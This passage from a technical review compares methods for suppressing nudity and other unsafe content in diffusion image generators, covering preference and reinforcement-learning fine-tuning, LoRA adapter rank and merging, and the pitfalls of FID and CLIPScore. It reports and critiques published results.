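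Relabelling doesn't fix the problem that Fu and colleagues found in the Diffusion-DPO loss, which can fall while the errors on both images rise. T2I-SPO also adds a step for pairs on which training makes slow progress. If the loss on a pair keeps falling at less than a fifth of the average rate, the program adds an altered copy of the pair to the batch, for example with sharper edges or different colours. This made the training loss fall faster and further, but that is weak evidence of a better model because the loss can fall even when the errors rise.

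### T2I-SPO on unsafe prompts

Ruan and his co-authors tested T2I-SPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against several older methods, including RECE, which, like UCE, edits the cross-attention weights with a formula. The safety cost in the last column comes from their own cost model.

| Method | I2P sexual prompts: IP | I2P sexual prompts: PickScore | Full I2P: IP | Full I2P: PickScore | Full I2P: safety cost |
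|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.90% | 19.33 | 35.49% | 19.56 | −4.21 |
| SLD, strong setting | 11.92% | 19.14 | 18.83% | 19.45 | −7.09 |
| RECE | 4.70% | 18.75 | 23.52% | 19.14 | −6.11 |
| AlignGuard | 10.53% | 18.82 | 13.18% | 18.94 | −6.14 |
| T2I-SPO | 4.40% | 19.38 | 17.07% | 19.61 | −7.73 |

On sexual prompts, T2I-SPO had both the lowest IP and the highest PickScore. On the full I2P set, AlignGuard's IP was 3.9 points lower than T2I-SPO's. That amounts to about 180 fewer flagged images if each of the 4,703 prompts produced one image, which is too many to attribute to chance. The composite reward may be responsible, since a shocking image with a moderate safety penalty and a high PickScore can still be preferred.

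Ruan and his co-authors point out that T2I-SPO still has the best safety cost on the full set, and conclude that its remaining unsafe images are less severe. They may be right, but the model that gives this score also helped to label the training pairs, as did PickScore. Of the methods compared, only T2I-SPO was trained towards these two scores, so the comparison favours it on every column except IP. A high PickScore on unsafe prompts is also ambiguous, because an image can get one by showing the unsafe content the prompt requested.

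T2I-SPO clearly suppresses nudity well, but its lead over AlignGuard depends on the prompts and on which body parts count. On the sexual subset of NSFW-56K, a collection of 56,000 prompts, NudeNet detected 1,993 exposed body parts in the original model's images, 470 in AlignGuard's and 303 in T2I-SPO's. These totals include feet, bellies and armpits. When only breasts, genitals and buttocks are counted, AlignGuard had 37 and T2I-SPO had 68. On the sexual prompts in I2P, the order reversed, with 30 for AlignGuard and 4 for T2I-SPO.

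On attack prompts from SneakyPrompt, a tool that searches for wording that gets past safeguards, IP was 5.5%, compared with 9.0% for ESD-u. On prompts from the MMA attack, it was 30.2%, compared with 33.8% for ESD-u. All of these methods left the model vulnerable to MMA.

### SafetyBPO: a second model to steer away from

*SafetyBPO*, which combines one positive preference with two negative ones, appeared in the Findings track of CVPR 2026. To generate an image, its released code loads two fine-tuned models, one positive and one negative. The code builds on Diffusion-DPO and on *Diffusion-NPO* (Wang, Shui and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a method for general image quality.

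Tee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diffusion Negative Preference Optimization Made Simple* that Diffusion-NPO trains its negative model with the preference labels swapped, so the model learns to favour the images that people rejected. During sampling, this model's prediction replaces the one that ordinary guidance makes without the prompt. This moves the image away from the negative model's prediction and towards the positive model's. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* describes a variant that leaves a base model unchanged and adds a multiple of the difference between the positive and negative models' predictions to the base model's own.

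The component ablation in *SafetyBPO* also covers four sets of adversarial prompts. The table gives the range of IP when either of the two negative terms is added.

| Training | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA | SneakyPrompt | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Positive text preference only | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Positive image preference only | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
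| Positive image preference and one negative term | 0.21–0.26 | 0.18–0.24 | 0.20–0.27 | 0.13–0.16 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Positive image preference and both negative terms | 0.16 | 0.075 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.11 |

The negative terms helped most against attacks. Adding both reduced IP by a little over half on I2P and P4D, by about three quarters on Ring-A-Bell and MMA, and by almost 90% on SneakyPrompt.

The positive text preference caused the distorted images that *SafetyBPO* calls semantic collapse, and it was also the least effective at suppressing unsafe content. The images lost their structure, yet most of the unsafe ones still counted as unsafe. The ruined UCE model, by contrast, had low IP on some prompts because recognisable content had disappeared. The final method leaves the text preference out of the positive branch and uses text only in the negative one, which is reasonable because the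 negative model never has to produce a good picture by itself.

The two-model design has a serious drawback for open models. If SafetyBPO trains its negative model as Diffusion-NPO does, that model has learned to favour unsafe images, and publishing it would give users a generator tuned for the content the developer wants to prevent. Withholding it would leave users with only the positive model, which had an IP of 0.26 on I2P instead of 0.11, if the third row of the table reflects that model's behaviour. A hosted service can keep the negative model private but still has to run both models, which doubles the computation and memory required, according to Tee and colleagues.

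### SafeDiffusion-R1: rewarding the model's own images

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Reinforcement learning instead has the current model generate new images throughout training, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OPSD-Erase also trains on the model's own outputs, but it trains the model to copy the reference model's next step instead of using a score.

*SafeDiffusion-R1* (Kumar, Deria and colleagues, 2026) scores images with HPS V2, a version of CLIP for predicting human preferences. HPS V2 turns an image and a prompt into unit vectors $z_x$ and $z_c$, and the product $z_x^\top z_c$ measures how well the image matches the prompt. For an unsafe prompt, this score would reward unsafe images, so the method shifts the text vector towards safety before computing the reward.

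The direction of the shift comes from eight short phrases. Five are safe, such as "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", and three describe sexual content. The program averages the vectors of each group, subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one and scales the result to length 1, which gives the safety direction $v$. The reward is then

$$r(x,c) = \begin{cases} z_x^\top z_c & \text{if } z_c^\top v \ge 0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{z_x^\top (z_c + \alpha v)}{\lVert z_c + \alpha v \rVert} & \text{if } z_c^\top v < 0 \end{cases}$$

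A prompt counts as unsafe if its vector points away from $v$. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift and was 0.5 in the experiments. The image generator still receives the original prompt, so it learns to produce an image for that prompt that fits the shifted text.

For any one unsafe prompt, the denominator is the same for every image. The ranking of the images therefore depends only on

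$$z_x^\top z_c + \alpha\, z_x^\top v$$

This has the same form as T2I-SPO's composite reward. The first term rewards a match with the prompt, the second rewards safety, and $\alpha$ corresponds to $\lambda$. Suppose an explicit image scores 0.30 for prompt match and −0.10 on the safety direction, while a clothed version scores 0.26 and 0.05. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, the clothed version gets the higher reward, 0.285 compared with 0.25. The explicit image would get the higher reward if $\alpha$ were below about 0.27.

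Training uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which came from work on language models. For each prompt, the model generates 16 images from the same starting noise, with fresh random noise at every step to make them differ. Each image's advantage $A_k$ compares its reward $r_k$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar r}{s_r + \delta}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward, $s_r$ is its standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The loss raises the probability of the denoising steps that led to images with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others. Unlike in T2I-SPO, the size of the difference counts, though only relative to the spread within the group. This also stops unsafe prompts, whose rewards differ more, from dominating the training.

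The training prompts were about 1,900 requests for nudity, written by the chatbot Grok, and more than 7,100 safe prompts about the number, position and colour of objects. The method needs no image pairs and no specially trained safety classifier.

Kumar and colleagues measured safety on the I2P prompts with NudeNet and with Q16, a classifier for inappropriate images in general. They report in their summary that training reduced inappropriate content from 48.9% to 18.07% and nudity detections from 646 to 15, but the two improvements come from different models.

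| Model | Exposed body parts | Inappropriate images |
|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 48.9% |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 18.07% |
| Variant with only unsafe phrases | 15 | 33.43% |

The main model is better overall, since 31 detections is still a 95% reduction. Although its unsafe training prompts covered only nudity, it also reduced the share of images flagged for violence from 46.3% to 17.3% and for self-harm from 47.9% to 15.9%. The share flagged for illegal activity fell less, from 40.0% to 26.0%.

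The paper's comparison with AlignGuard appears to understate SafeDiffusion-R1's advantage. It gives AlignGuard an overall rate of 19.82%, even though all five category rates listed for AlignGuard are above 20%. Those five average 27.9%, compared with 19.2% for SafeDiffusion-R1 on the same categories.

### Where the GenEval gain comes from

SafeDiffusion-R1 raised the overall GenEval score from 42.08% to 47.83%. Its 7,100 safe prompts were in the style of GenEval, and a second version without them improved much less, so much of the gain probably came from those prompts.

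| GenEval task | Original model | Nudity prompts only | Nudity and GenEval-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 97.81% | 96.88% | 99.06% |
| Two objects | 39.65% | 43.94% | 61.36% |
| Counting | 31.56% | 35.00% | 30.00% |
| Colours | 74.73% | 78.19% | 76.33% |
| Position | 3.00% | 4.00% | 9.75% |
| Colours of several objects | 5.75% | 6.75% | 10.50% |
| Overall | 42.08% | 44.12% | 47.83% |

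About two thirds of the gain disappears without the GenEval-style prompts. Most of the rest could be chance, because a two-point difference on 2,212 images is only about twice the sampling error, even if the images are treated as independent. The two-object and position tasks improved most with the extra prompts, which trained the model directly on those tasks.

For safe prompts, the reward is the HPS V2 score alone, so the training combines ordinary preference training with safety training. Other preference methods raise GenEval scores without any safety objective, as Fu and colleagues' safeguarded DPO did on FLUX. The GenEval gain therefore most likely comes from training on similar prompts with a reward for matching them. Confirming this would require training on the safe prompts alone and reporting GenEval for that model, which Kumar and colleagues don't do.

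The result of training on nudity prompts alone is still encouraging, because the model's GenEval score did not fall even without safe prompts to protect its ordinary abilities. However, training still rewarded the model for matching the non-sexual parts of the unsafe prompts.

### ForceForget: a safety reward plus a caption reward

*ForceForget* (Han and Li, 2026) also applies reinforcement learning to Stable Diffusion 1.4. It uses DDPO, an earlier algorithm that likewise adjusts the denoising steps based on the finished images' rewards. The training prompts are just four words: "nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic".

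The safety reward comes from an image classifier that gives a probability for "neutral" and another for "porn":

$$r_{\text{safe}} = p_{\text{neutral}} - 2\,p_{\text{porn}}$$

Han and Li add an alignment reward, because a model trained only for safety could satisfy the classifier with arbitrary pictures. BLIP, a captioning model, describes the generated image, and a filter $\tau$ deletes sexual words from the caption. The reward is the CLIP match between the image and the filtered caption, plus its match with a fixed sentence $c_\phi$, "a photo of person wearing cloth":

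$$r_{\text{align}} = \text{CLIP}\big(x, \tau(\text{BLIP}(x))\big) + \text{CLIP}(x, c_\phi)$$

The total reward is $\lambda_1 r_{\text{safe}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{align}}$, where each part is first scaled from 0 to 1 and both weights are 1. If the prompt "naked" produces a picture that BLIP describes as "a nude woman with blond hair", the filtered caption is "a woman with blond hair". A clothed picture of her should match that caption about as well, and it earns more from the rest of the reward.

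The alignment reward does not measure prompt fidelity, because it compares the image with a caption of that same image, not with the user's prompt. If the model drew kitchens when asked for beaches, BLIP would describe kitchens and that part of the reward would stay high. This may be harmless during training, since one-word prompts contain little detail to follow, but the reward does not directly protect fidelity to longer prompts. The reward's fixed sentence about clothing effectively serves as a safety reward.

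The results of training with each reward alone support this reading. The table shows the share of images without nudity on I2P's sexual prompts and the CLIPScore on COCO captions. The combined run used more captions and ten more epochs, so small differences between it and the single-reward runs mean little.

| Reward | Images without nudity | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 96.13% | 29.84 |
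| Alignment only | 93.89% | 31.01 |
| Both | 97.96% | 30.79 |

Han and Li say that the model struggles to remove nudity when trained with the alignment reward alone. Yet its share of nudity-free images came within about two points of the share with the safety reward alone, whereas only 78.3% of images from the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5 were free of nudity in a separate test on sexual prompts. The alignment reward also kept CLIPScore more than a point higher than the safety reward did. The safety-only run's CLIPScore was 21.16 ten epochs earlier, so that run may have been unstable, unless the figure is a misprint.

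Han and Li also tried different weights. Doubling the weight of the safety reward reduced the share of images without nudity from 97.96% to 81.95%, although it should have strengthened suppression. Doubling the alignment weight reduced the share to 91.41%. Variation between training runs is a more likely cause than the weights. Across all five settings, including changes to the classifier's weights, the models that removed more nudity tended to have lower CLIPScores, from 31.00 for the model with 81.95% of images free of nudity to 30.79 for the one with 97.96%. The settings seem to have moved the model along one trade-off curve without producing a better curve.

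On all 4,703 I2P prompts, the finished model reduced exposed body parts from 810 to 38. It produced no nudity on Ring-A-Bell or MMA prompts and almost none on P4D. Han and Li attribute part of this to a small extra layer for the last four text tokens in cross-attention, which sped up the removal of nudity. The protection also carried over to image editing. When users supplied a nude photograph as the starting picture, 96.4% of the outputs contained no nudity, compared with 28.6% for the best of five older methods.

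On 6,000 COCO captions, CLIPScore fell from 31.33 to 30.53 and FID rose from 19.59 to 26.73. RECE had a similar CLIPScore of 30.49 and a better FID of 22.12, but it left 92 exposed body parts. On SDXL, CLIPScore fell more, from 31.41 to 29.85. Han and Li acknowledge that some harmless images lose quality and that reinforcement learning can push a model towards cartoons or illustrations. They also note that fixed weights may penalize mildly unsafe images too much and highly unsafe ones too little.

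### Does online training prevent forgetting?

Kumar and colleagues argue that training on fixed data causes catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of abilities learned earlier, and that training on the model's current images avoids it. A plausible reason is that the model adjusts the probabilities of images it already makes instead of imitating images from elsewhere, and the feedback changes as the model does.

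Their reward experiments show that this is not enough. Every trained model in the table below used the same online method. The unsafe score is NudeNet's average on prompts for nudity.

| Reward | Unsafe score | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.99 | 90.91 | 27.07 |
| Penalty for matching unsafe prompts, with no safe prompts | 0.018 | 167.49 | 23.31 |
| CLIP reward for safe prompts and penalty for unsafe ones | 0.246 | 99.59 | 28.76 |
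| Shifted text target | 0.002 | 98.52 | 28.74 |

When trained with only a penalty, the model produced structureless images that matched no prompt. Online training did not prevent this, but a reward for matching safe prompts did, whether or not the text target for unsafe prompts was shifted. Kumari and colleagues saw the same failure when they raised the denoising error on an unwanted concept.

Even a positive target can fail. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the short list of safe phrases with a longer, more varied one, the GenEval score fell to 10.8%. It is hard to see why a reward that shifts only unsafe prompts would destroy the model's ability to draw ordinary objects. The paper's pseudocode may explain the drop, because it applies the shift to every prompt, while the formula applies it only to unsafe ones. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the longer list could also have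 pulled safe prompts away from their meaning.

SafeDiffusion-R1 also has a KL penalty, which compares the current model with the version that generated the latest images. This limits the size of each update but doesn't tie the model to the original, so many small updates can still add up to a large change. Kumar and colleagues report low divergence throughout training, which shows that the updates were small but gives little indication of how far the model had moved by the end.

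On 3,000 COCO captions, FID rose from 37.35 to 52.28, which suggests that the model's images changed a fair amount. ESD scored 40.73 and UCE 37.41. The match between images and captions hardly changed. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to training on generated images, which differ from COCO's photographs. They also suggest that other methods achieve a low FID by reducing variety, which is unconvincing because a loss of variety normally raises FID. Part of the change could be a shift towards the polished style that HPS V2 rewards, and some users might like the result. But becoming worse at ordinary photographs is still a loss of capability, even if the model draws the right objects.

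ForceForget's experiments on erasing objects are a more direct test. Han and Li repeated the test in which each model should forget one kind of object and keep the other nine, using the alignment reward without the safety reward. On average across the ten models, a classifier recognised the objects to be kept in 74.4% of images from ForceForget, which trains online, compared with 78.5% for the original model and about 63% for ESD. RECE, which never trains on new images, showed no loss, at 78.7%.

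OPSD-Erase also trains on the model's own images, yet its FID on Stable Diffusion 1.4 barely changed. The difference probably comes from how the two methods train on harmless prompts. OPSD-Erase treats any change from the reference model as an error, whereas SafeDiffusion-R1 rewards high HPS V2 scores, and an image can score higher by departing from the original.

A fair test of online training would vary only the source of the images. One model would learn from images it generates during training, and another from images the original model generated beforehand. Both would use the same reward, prompts and number of updates. Neither Kumar and colleagues nor Han and Li report such a comparison.

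## Adapter size and merging

The loss and the training pairs define the intended change in safety fine-tuning, but the effect also depends on how many weights training can alter and in which layers. Developers mostly control this through LoRA adapters, by choosing their rank, the layers they attach to and how to combine them.

### How rank limits the change

An adapter of rank $r$ adds the product $BA$ to a weight matrix. If $a_k$ is the $k$-th row of $A$ and $b_k$ is the $k$-th column of $B$, the layer's output for an input $h$ changes by

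$$BAh = \sum_{k=1}^{r} b_k\,(a_k^\top h)$$

An input orthogonal to all $r$ vectors $a_k$ gives the same output as before, and any change in the output is a linear combination of the $r$ vectors $b_k$. A higher rank therefore allows more ways to suppress unsafe content, but also more ways to disturb harmless images. Rank doesn't limit the size of the change, because even a rank-1 adapter can have large weights.

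Liu and colleagues trained AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 1.5 at four ranks.

| Measure | No adapter | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IP (lower is better) | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| FID (lower is better) | 69.77 | 68.68 | 70.96 | 73.42 | 77.67 |
| CLIPScore (higher is better) | 33.52 | 32.87 | 32.32 | 31.91 | 30.99 |

Raising the rank from 2 to 8 improved suppression, lowering IP by 0.05, but it reduced quality, raising FID by 4.74 and lowering CLIPScore by 0.96. Doubling the rank to 16 reduced quality by about as much again and left IP unchanged.

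Liu et al. use rank 4 and describe it as a good balance. Rank 2 looks at least as good, since it scored better on both quality measures and its IP was only 0.01 higher, which could easily be variation between training runs.

The best rank for one method may not suit another. Park and colleagues use rank 32 for DUO, yet erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 raised FID on COCO captions only from 13.52 to 13.65 at a $\beta$ of 500. Erasing violence at the same rank gave an FID of 13.37 at a $\beta$ of 1,000 and 18.28 at 500. The rank limits how many directions training can use, and the loss determines how far the weights move along them.

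A higher rank can help retention. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026) describes SuPLoRA, which freezes one of the adapter's two matrices after filling it with directions chosen to avoid a broader parent concept, such as "dog" when the target is one breed. One direction captured 89.79% of the information needed for this, and three captured 98.01%. The CLIPScore for parent concepts rose from 25.43 to 26.10. But freezing the same matrix in an ordinary adapter raised that score from 25.19 to 26.08, so much of the benefit may come from training fewer parameters.

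### One adapter or seven

Liu and his co-authors found that AlignGuard's performance declined as they added unsafe concepts, so they trained each of the seven category adapters, which they call safety experts, on its own category's pairs. They then merged the experts into one adapter. The table gives the IP on each category's test prompts.

| Prompts | That category's expert | Best of the seven experts | One adapter trained on everything | Merged experts |
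|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Harassment | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Violence | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Self-harm | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Sexual | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Shocking | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Illegal | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The merged experts average 0.07. The paper reports an average of 0.16 for the single adapter, but its seven category figures average about 0.20. Differences in the number of prompts per category can't explain the gap, because 0.16 is the lowest of the seven figures.

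Merging clearly improved suppression, but specialisation may not be the reason. Only the hate and violence experts were the best of the seven on their own categories, and the self-harm expert tied for worst on self-harm. More training could also explain the improvement. The seven experts trained for 2,000 steps each, or 14,000 in total, so a single adapter trained for 2,000 steps would have had a seventh as much training. The comparison also covers only IP, so it doesn't show which approach better preserves harmless images.

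Park and his co-authors found that training on violence was less stable than training on nudity. They trained a separate adapter for each of DUO's four violent concepts, then merged the adapters.

### Co-Merge, step by step

Liu and his co-authors call their merging algorithm Co-Merge. It assumes that different experts store their most important changes in different neurons, and it copies each neuron from a single expert:

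1. Draw 100 unsafe prompts from the training data, spread evenly over the categories.
2. Run every prompt through the model once for each expert, with only that expert loaded.
3. For each prompt and neuron, compare the sizes of the experts' activations, ignoring the sign, and give one point to the expert with the largest.
4. Copy each neuron from the expert with the most points for it.

This invented example has four prompts and two experts, one for violence and one for nudity, with three neurons each. The first number in each cell is the violence expert's activation and the second is the nudity expert's.

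| Prompt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent prompt A | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Violent prompt B | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Sexual prompt A | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Sexual prompt B | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Points | 3 to 1 | 0 to 4 | 3 to 1 |
| Copied from | Violence expert | Nudity expert | Violence expert |

The merged adapter takes neurons 1 and 3 from the violence expert and neuron 2 from the nudity expert. Neuron 3 shows a weakness of counting points. The nudity expert's activation of 0.9 is by far the largest for that neuron, but it gets only one point, so the merged adapter leaves it out.

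Co-Merge also never runs safe prompts, so it can select a neuron that responds strongly to every prompt as easily as one that responds only to unsafe content. A natural extension would be to run safe prompts too and penalise neurons that respond to them.

The merged adapter may also have more capacity than any one expert. If a "neuron" is one output of an adapter layer, the merged layer combines rows from as many as seven rank-4 updates, so its rank could be as high as 28. A single adapter with a higher rank and the same total training would be a fairer comparison.

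### Other ways to merge

Liu and his co-authors compared Co-Merge with four general merging methods.

| Method | IP | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.51 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
| Git Re-Basin | 0.30 | 69.98 | 33.40 |
| Task Vectors | 0.25 | 179.60 | 4.80 |
| Model Soups | 0.14 | 69.83 | 33.40 |
| TIES | 0.09 | 79.79 | 28.85 |
| Co-Merge | 0.07 | 70.96 | 32.32 |

In their simplest forms, Task Vectors and Model Soups differ only in scale. If $\Delta W_i$ is the weight change from expert $i$, both add

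$$\Delta W = s \sum_{i=1}^{7} \Delta W_i$$

to the original weights. Task Vectors adds the changes together, so $s = 1$ unless the developer chooses a smaller value, while Model Soups averages them, so $s = 1/7$. Where all seven experts make the same change, averaging keeps it at its original size and adding makes it seven times as large. The experts probably do share many changes, since each one lowered IP in every category. This would explain why Task Vectors destroyed the model.

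Averaging seven experts shrinks any change that only one of them makes to a seventh of its size. This fits the results for Model Soups, which barely affected quality but had twice Co-Merge's IP. Git Re-Basin, which tries to line up matching neurons before averaging, suppressed less than any single expert. TIES, which drops small changes and resolves conflicts between positive and negative ones, came close to Co-Merge on suppression but damaged quality much more.

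Liu and his co-authors write that Co-Merge consistently outperforms the alternatives, but it does so only on IP. The strongest evidence for Co-Merge comes from a different experiment, in which they used only 10 prompts to merge the experts. IP was 0.08, FID was 70.73 and CLIPScore was 33.35, so prompt fidelity almost matched that of Model Soups and suppression was much stronger. A developer could try Model Soups with a scale somewhat above $1/7$, which might narrow the gap.

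Liu et al. recommend adding the merged adapter to the model's weights before release and publishing only the sum, so that users can't simply detach the adapter. This helps only if the original, unsafe weights are still private, unlike those of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which anyone can download.

### Choosing an adapter for each prompt

A developer can also avoid a permanent merge. *DyME* (2025) trains a rank-8 adapter for each concept and combines only those needed for a given image. During training, it penalises overlap between randomly chosen pairs of adapters so that they interfere less when used together.

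*UnHype* (2026) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce an adapter from the prompt. Its retention term acts directly on the adapter's weights. For a concept $c$ to be kept, it penalises

$$\lVert H(c, s) - H(c, 0) \rVert_2^2$$

where $H(c,s)$ is the adapter after $s$ simulated training steps and $H(c,0)$ is an adapter that changes nothing. A safe prompt should therefore leave the model almost as it was.

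On Stable Diffusion 1.4, rank-1 adapters produced this way reduced the number of exposed body parts on the I2P prompts from 743 to 8. FID on COCO captions went from 14.10 to 13.45 and CLIPScore from 31.34 to 31.43. Strong suppression of nudity therefore doesn't require a high rank, at least when the adapter can vary with the prompt. But the hypernetwork reacts partly to individual words, and images for prompts such as "a naked mole rat in a burrow" sometimes changed. The hypernetwork is also a separate component, so users of an open model could leave it out.

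### Which layers to train

ESD has two versions: ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains the others. Both use the same loss, so comparing them is a useful way to test how the choice of layers affects the results. *UnHype* includes both versions in its comparisons.

| Test | ESD-x | ESD-u |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity: exposed body parts remaining | 315 | 123 |
| Nudity: CLIPScore on COCO | 30.69 | 30.21 |
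| One object erased: images in which a classifier still recognised it | 28.3% | 13.0% |
| One object erased: accuracy on nine other objects | 97.4% | 88.7% |
| Ten objects erased: images in which a classifier still recognised them | 30% | 0% |
| Ten objects erased: CLIPScore on COCO | 25.04 | 22.52 |

ESD-u suppressed more and preserved less in all three tests, but it also trains many more weights, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of placement and size.

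Park and his co-authors leave the cross-attention layers untrained in DUO so that unlearning depends as little as possible on the prompt's wording. They acknowledge that removing visual features directly makes it harder to preserve other images, which is one reason DUO needs its penalty at pure noise.

ForceForget trains with a safety reward and a caption reward. Han and Li are concerned that changing the self-attention layers could harm ordinary pictures of people. They add LoRA adapters to the image network and an extra trainable layer, the safe adapter, in cross-attention. The safe adapter processes only the last four text positions, which are usually padding because the text encoder pads short prompts to a fixed length. A word like "nudity" sits near the front, where changes would disrupt the prompt's meaning. The padding can still influence the whole picture, because in Stable Diffusion's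 text encoder each position also carries information from the words before it.

Results on Ring-A-Bell and MMA show that this placement didn't make ForceForget easy to bypass with reworded prompts. The model could also still depict celebrities fairly well. A face detector recognised the intended celebrity in 90.7% of its images, the second-best result among the methods compared. The safe adapter doesn't transfer directly to FLUX, where text and image positions attend to each other in both directions.

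Some methods change even fewer weights. In *SPEED* (2025), which edits cross-attention with a formula, changing only the value matrices gave the best balance between erasure and preservation, while changing the key matrices as well erased too much. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) changes only the first block of the text encoder and leaves the image network unchanged. This is a weak safeguard for an open model if users can restore the original text encoder.

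### Training only the relevant blocks

Newer image generators such as FLUX are built from a long series of transformer blocks. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, look for the blocks that matter most for a concept and train only those. For each block, they measure how much a word $j$ contributes to image position $i$:

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_h \text{attn}^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j W^h_o \Big\rVert_2$$

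Here $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to word $j$ in attention head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the word's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. They average this over image positions, prompts and random seeds, and pick the blocks with the highest scores. To check the choice, they give those blocks a neutral prompt and see whether the concept disappears.

They then used Concept Ablation to erase 30 artists' styles from PixArt-α, one at a time. Training 5 of its 28 blocks removed the styles about as well as training all of them, with a better FID, less damage to related styles and about 30% less memory. This is good evidence that choosing which blocks to train can improve retention without much loss of erasure, but it covers only styles. Some styles were spread across many more blocks than others, with Van Gogh's needing about 12 and Picasso's 6 to 8. An unsafe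 concept as varied as violence could involve even more.

*Empty SPACE* adds a penalty to UCE's formula that sets most of the cross-attention key and value weights to zero. Varying the strength of this penalty on Juggernaut-XL, a model based on SDXL, produced another trade-off curve. The paper used prompts without nudity to measure KID, which, like FID, is a distance between sets of images.

| Penalty strength | Images with nudity | KID (lower is better) |
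|---|---|---|
| UCE, no penalty | 55 | 0.004 |
| 0.025 | 48 | 0.004 |
| 0.030 | 30 | 0.006 |
| 0.032 | 29 | 0.007 |
| 0.040 | 19 | 0.011 |

The resulting weights are sparse, but the edit is large and widespread. The penalty applies to the weights themselves, not to their change from the original values, so it also deletes weights that have nothing to do with nudity. Using the method to erase Van Gogh's style from SDXL also damaged Picasso's style. CLIP, used as a classifier, recognised Picasso in only 58% of the images meant to be in his style, down from 100%, and still recognised Van Gogh in 72% of those meant to be in Van Gogh's.

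## Measuring suppression and lost capability

Comparisons of adapters, losses and training pairs rely mostly on IP, FID and CLIPScore. Each metric has faults that matter when two methods score similarly, and none measures how a model handles harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones.

### Why FID values differ so much

To compute FID, a vision network called Inception turns each image into 2,048 numbers. The program then calculates the mean and covariance of those numbers for each set of images. If the generated images have mean $\mu$ and covariance $A$, and the real ones have mean $\nu$ and covariance $B$, the distance, as *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) defines it, is

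$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu - \nu \rVert_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}(A) + \mathrm{Tr}(B) - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\big(A^{1/2} B A^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

Researchers estimate the means and covariances from a limited number of images, and the errors make the two sets look further apart than they are. Suppose both sets contain $n$ images from the same source, so the true distance is zero. Their sample means still differ by chance, and the first part of the formula has an expected value of $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(A)/n$, which is ten times as large with 3,000 images as with 30,000. Errors in the covariances, which have about 2.1 million distinct entries each, add to the bias. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compares the training and test halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The FID between them was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images, and was falling towards zero as the number of images grew.

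FID values from different papers therefore can't be compared directly. The table below gives scores on COCO captions for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 before any safety training. One row comes from *EraseFlow* (Kusumba, Patel and colleagues, 2025), which retested several older methods alongside its own.

| Source | Captions | FID | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3,000 | 69.77 | 33.52 |
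| Kumar and colleagues | 3,000 | 37.35 | – |
| Han and Li | 6,000 | 19.59 | 31.33 |
| Kusumba and colleagues | 10,000 | 18.92 | 26.38 |
| Park and colleagues | 30,000 | 13.52 | 30.95 |

FID falls as the number of captions rises, but sample size can't be the only cause, because the FIDs in the first two rows differ by a factor of almost two with the same number of captions. *FLD+* (2024) notes that compressing or resizing images can change FID considerably, so image preparation may explain part of the gap. The CLIPScores also differ by up to seven points, probably because they come from different versions of CLIP.

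Using the same number of images for every method doesn't fully remove the bias in FID. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the bias depends on the model, so one model can score better than another only because its bias is smaller. The paper suggests extrapolating the score to an infinite number of images. KID, a related distance, avoids the bias. In AlignGuard's ablation, the contrastive term improved FID by 3.86 points on 3,000 images. The improvement may well be real, but its exact size is uncertain without such a correction or repeated runs.

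FID can also improve when a model has lost abilities. In tests by Kusumba and colleagues, erasing nudity with MACE lowered FID from 18.92 to 17.11. When Park and colleagues used DUO to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 3, FID fell from 21.83 to 21.26 at a $\beta$ of 500 and to 20.49 at 250, even though the lower value lets the model change more. A lower FID means the images have become statistically more like COCO's photographs, which could happen because they have become plainer. A lower FID is therefore weak evidence that the model still does what it did before.

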